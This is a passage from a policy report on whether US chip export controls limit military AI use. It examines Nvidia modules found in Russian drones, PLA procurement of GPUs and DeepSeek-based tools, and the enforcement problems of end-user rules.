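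Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war, but Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were Jetson Orins. Finding a module does not prove that a weapon chose its own target. The evidence for autonomous targeting is strong for the Zaporizhzhia drone, because of the code and the lack of radio traffic, and weaker for the missile. On the Ukrainian side, Tom's Hardware reports that quadcopters were killing Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

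The recovered modules do not show how much compute was used in training. Eight H20s running at 40 percent of their peak could repeat the training of YOLOX-X, the large object detector in Epoch AI's records, in about two weeks. A recognizer for fuel tanks or trucks could probably start from such a model and need much less compute. Collecting images of the right targets from the right height and in bad weather may be harder, but an army that already flies camera drones every day has plenty of these.

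Wider restrictions on trade with Russia cover small modules, but some still get through. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the missile's module dates from March 2025, three years after those restrictions began. Ukrainian authorities say about 60 percent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China. Nvidia sells the modules for a few hundred dollars and says it cannot track them after a sale. Cutting off the supply would still hurt Russia, because Ukrainian intelligence believes the country cannot yet fully replace foreign parts, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026). Investigators would have to trace resellers to cut off the supply, and a performance threshold would not help them.

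### What the Chinese military asks for

The best public evidence on systems farther from the weapon comes from the purchase requests of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024. Units wanted software to sharpen sensor readings, merge data from many sources and advise commanders on decisions, including which targets to strike. These are typical command post tasks, and the software for many of them would fit on a small server, since two H20 chips can hold a language model with 70 billion parameters.

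Procurement requests for particular models have become common. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe one such request from August 2025 for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

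The table lists some hardware that military buyers have requested or contracted for. The first three rows come from McFaul and Bresnick, and the last two from WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

| Buyer | Hardware | Approximate scale |
|---|---|---|
| PLA research laboratory, May 2025 | 16 H100s, to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with DeepSeek and Qwen models | 2 percent of 12 million TPP |
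| PLA, July 2025 | One server with H20s, for simulation | 0.2 percent of 12 million TPP if it holds eight chips |
| PLA unit, July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier with V100s or A100s | 10,000 processor cores for six weeks |
| National University of Defense Technology | Cluster of 474 nodes for about $55 million | 1.6 times 12 million TPP if each node holds eight A100s |
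| Joint Logistics Support Force | About $2.8 million of rented GPU time | 1.4 million chip-hours at $2 each |

The two requests for specific chips are tiny compared with what a company needs to train leading language models. The last two rows are larger, but the university's cluster cost only about $116,000 per node, so most nodes probably do not hold eight leading chips. The rented GPU time would amount to half of what DeepSeek used for V3, but the framework contract only sets terms for future orders, and the buyer may never spend the full amount.

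WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. The A100 appears in 177 of them, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. One record can cover many chips, and some of the A100 records may date from before October 2022, when the chip was still legal to sell to China.

WireScreen describes the PLA as having acquired these chips, but The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the records do not show whether controlled chips reached the military. A Reuters review of military papers, patents and tenders, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), has a similar limit, since the reporters could not establish whether all the products existed. The records are therefore good evidence of demand but weak evidence of supply, and they would not include secret purchases.

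Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons. The requests show that some units want them anyway, while others require Chinese technology. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell from their data how widely the PLA uses American hardware.

### The argument from data and commercial models

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that officials have focused on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and neglected how armies already use AI for surveillance and targeting. The paper mainly criticizes training-compute thresholds such as 10²⁶ operations, but much of its criticism also applies to chip limits. An army can fine-tune a commercial foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) or build a small model for one task, and both may require little compute.

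Khlaaf and colleagues think the data matter more than the hardware. Companies train foundation models partly on personal information, which can also help an army identify and follow people. Keeping a model's weights private does not fully prevent this, because attackers can recover some training data by querying the model. Khlaaf and colleagues propose removing personal data from commercial models, restricting trade in such data, and considering whether to keep military systems separate from commercial ones.

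Khlaaf and colleagues' main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems the Israeli military has used for targeting in Gaza. These show how much harm targeting software can do without a frontier model. But they acknowledge that none of the three is a foundation model, so the examples support their claim about personal data better than their claim that commercial models spread military capability. The DeepSeek requests, most of which came later, are better evidence for the second claim.

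The proposed remedy is incomplete, because a government with its own surveillance records does not need a chatbot's training data to find people. Khlaaf and colleagues also go too far in calling the link between compute and capability false, since it holds among similar models.

### The case for controlling large models

The Bureau of Industry and Security bases its argument for the controls on large models. In its 2023 rule (Justia, 2023), the bureau says China wants advanced chips for AI models that serve its goal of "surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies".

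McFaul and Bresnick give evidence for this view. China's commercial laboratories build its best models, often on American chips, and the PLA then adopts them. If the controls slow those laboratories, they also delay the military, even if the military has no trouble getting its own chips. This seems most plausible for planning and intelligence work, where a model has to combine reports, maps and orders, and a better general model should give better answers. It also applies to cyber operations.

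Militaries can also use large models to improve small ones. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a proposal to use OpenAI's image generator to help Pentagon computers "see" the battlefield. An army could use such a generator to make images of rare targets and train a drone's recognition model on them. Yet image generators usually take far less compute to train than leading language models, and an army would need only one good generator.

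The benefit for swarms depends on when the planning happens. A large model in a data center could assign routes and targets before launch, as the request for a DeepSeek-based command system suggests. Once jamming cuts the links, each drone must rely on its own processor. The group over Zaporizhzhia gave off no radio signals, so it either followed an earlier plan or coordinated in some other way.

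Export controls cannot remove models that the PLA has already downloaded. They can only affect the quality and timing of later models, so their military value depends on how far they hold back China's civilian developers. A delay of a few months might matter in planning or cyber operations, but it would hardly matter for a drone that can already recognize fuel tanks.

### Military end-user rules

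American rules also restrict military buyers directly, regardless of a chip's TPP. Exporters need a license for many ordinary products if they know that the Chinese military will use them. They also need one for shipments to organizations on the Entity List, a US blacklist that has included the National University of Defense Technology since 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised its end-use rules along with the chip limits in 2023, and the January 2026 rule on H200 sales bars military users. In principle, such rules can cover even a $249 drone module that is below the chip performance thresholds.

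In practice, the export controls depend on what the exporter knows. WireScreen found 374 suppliers involved in the Chinese military's purchases, from large public companies to firms with a single employee. Some military units asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, which made the purchases look domestic. The controls caused failed tenders and shortages, but WireScreen concludes they did not cut off access.

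Deciding who counts as military is also difficult. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), a state telecommunications institute awarded a contract for four A100s for a communications platform. According to a separate WireScreen announcement, Tsinghua University awarded contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026. Tsinghua has documented ties to China's defense sector, but it also trains civilian engineers and runs ordinary research. A rule that treats the whole university as military blocks harmless work, but exempting it as civilian leaves a way for chips to reach the armed forces.

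IAPS argues that nobody can reliably verify who uses H200s once the chips are in China. Owners can move the chips or let others use them without telling the exporter, and American companies cannot ensure that Chinese cloud providers check their customers. The rented GPU time in the table is even harder to police because the chips stay in a commercial data center and the military sends its work over a network, so there is no shipment to stop.

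One proposed remedy is location verification, which would help regulators find out where a chip is. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) assesses it as a response to large-scale smuggling. It could expose a chip that has left its licensed data center, but it wouldn't reveal that the military is renting a chip that is still there.
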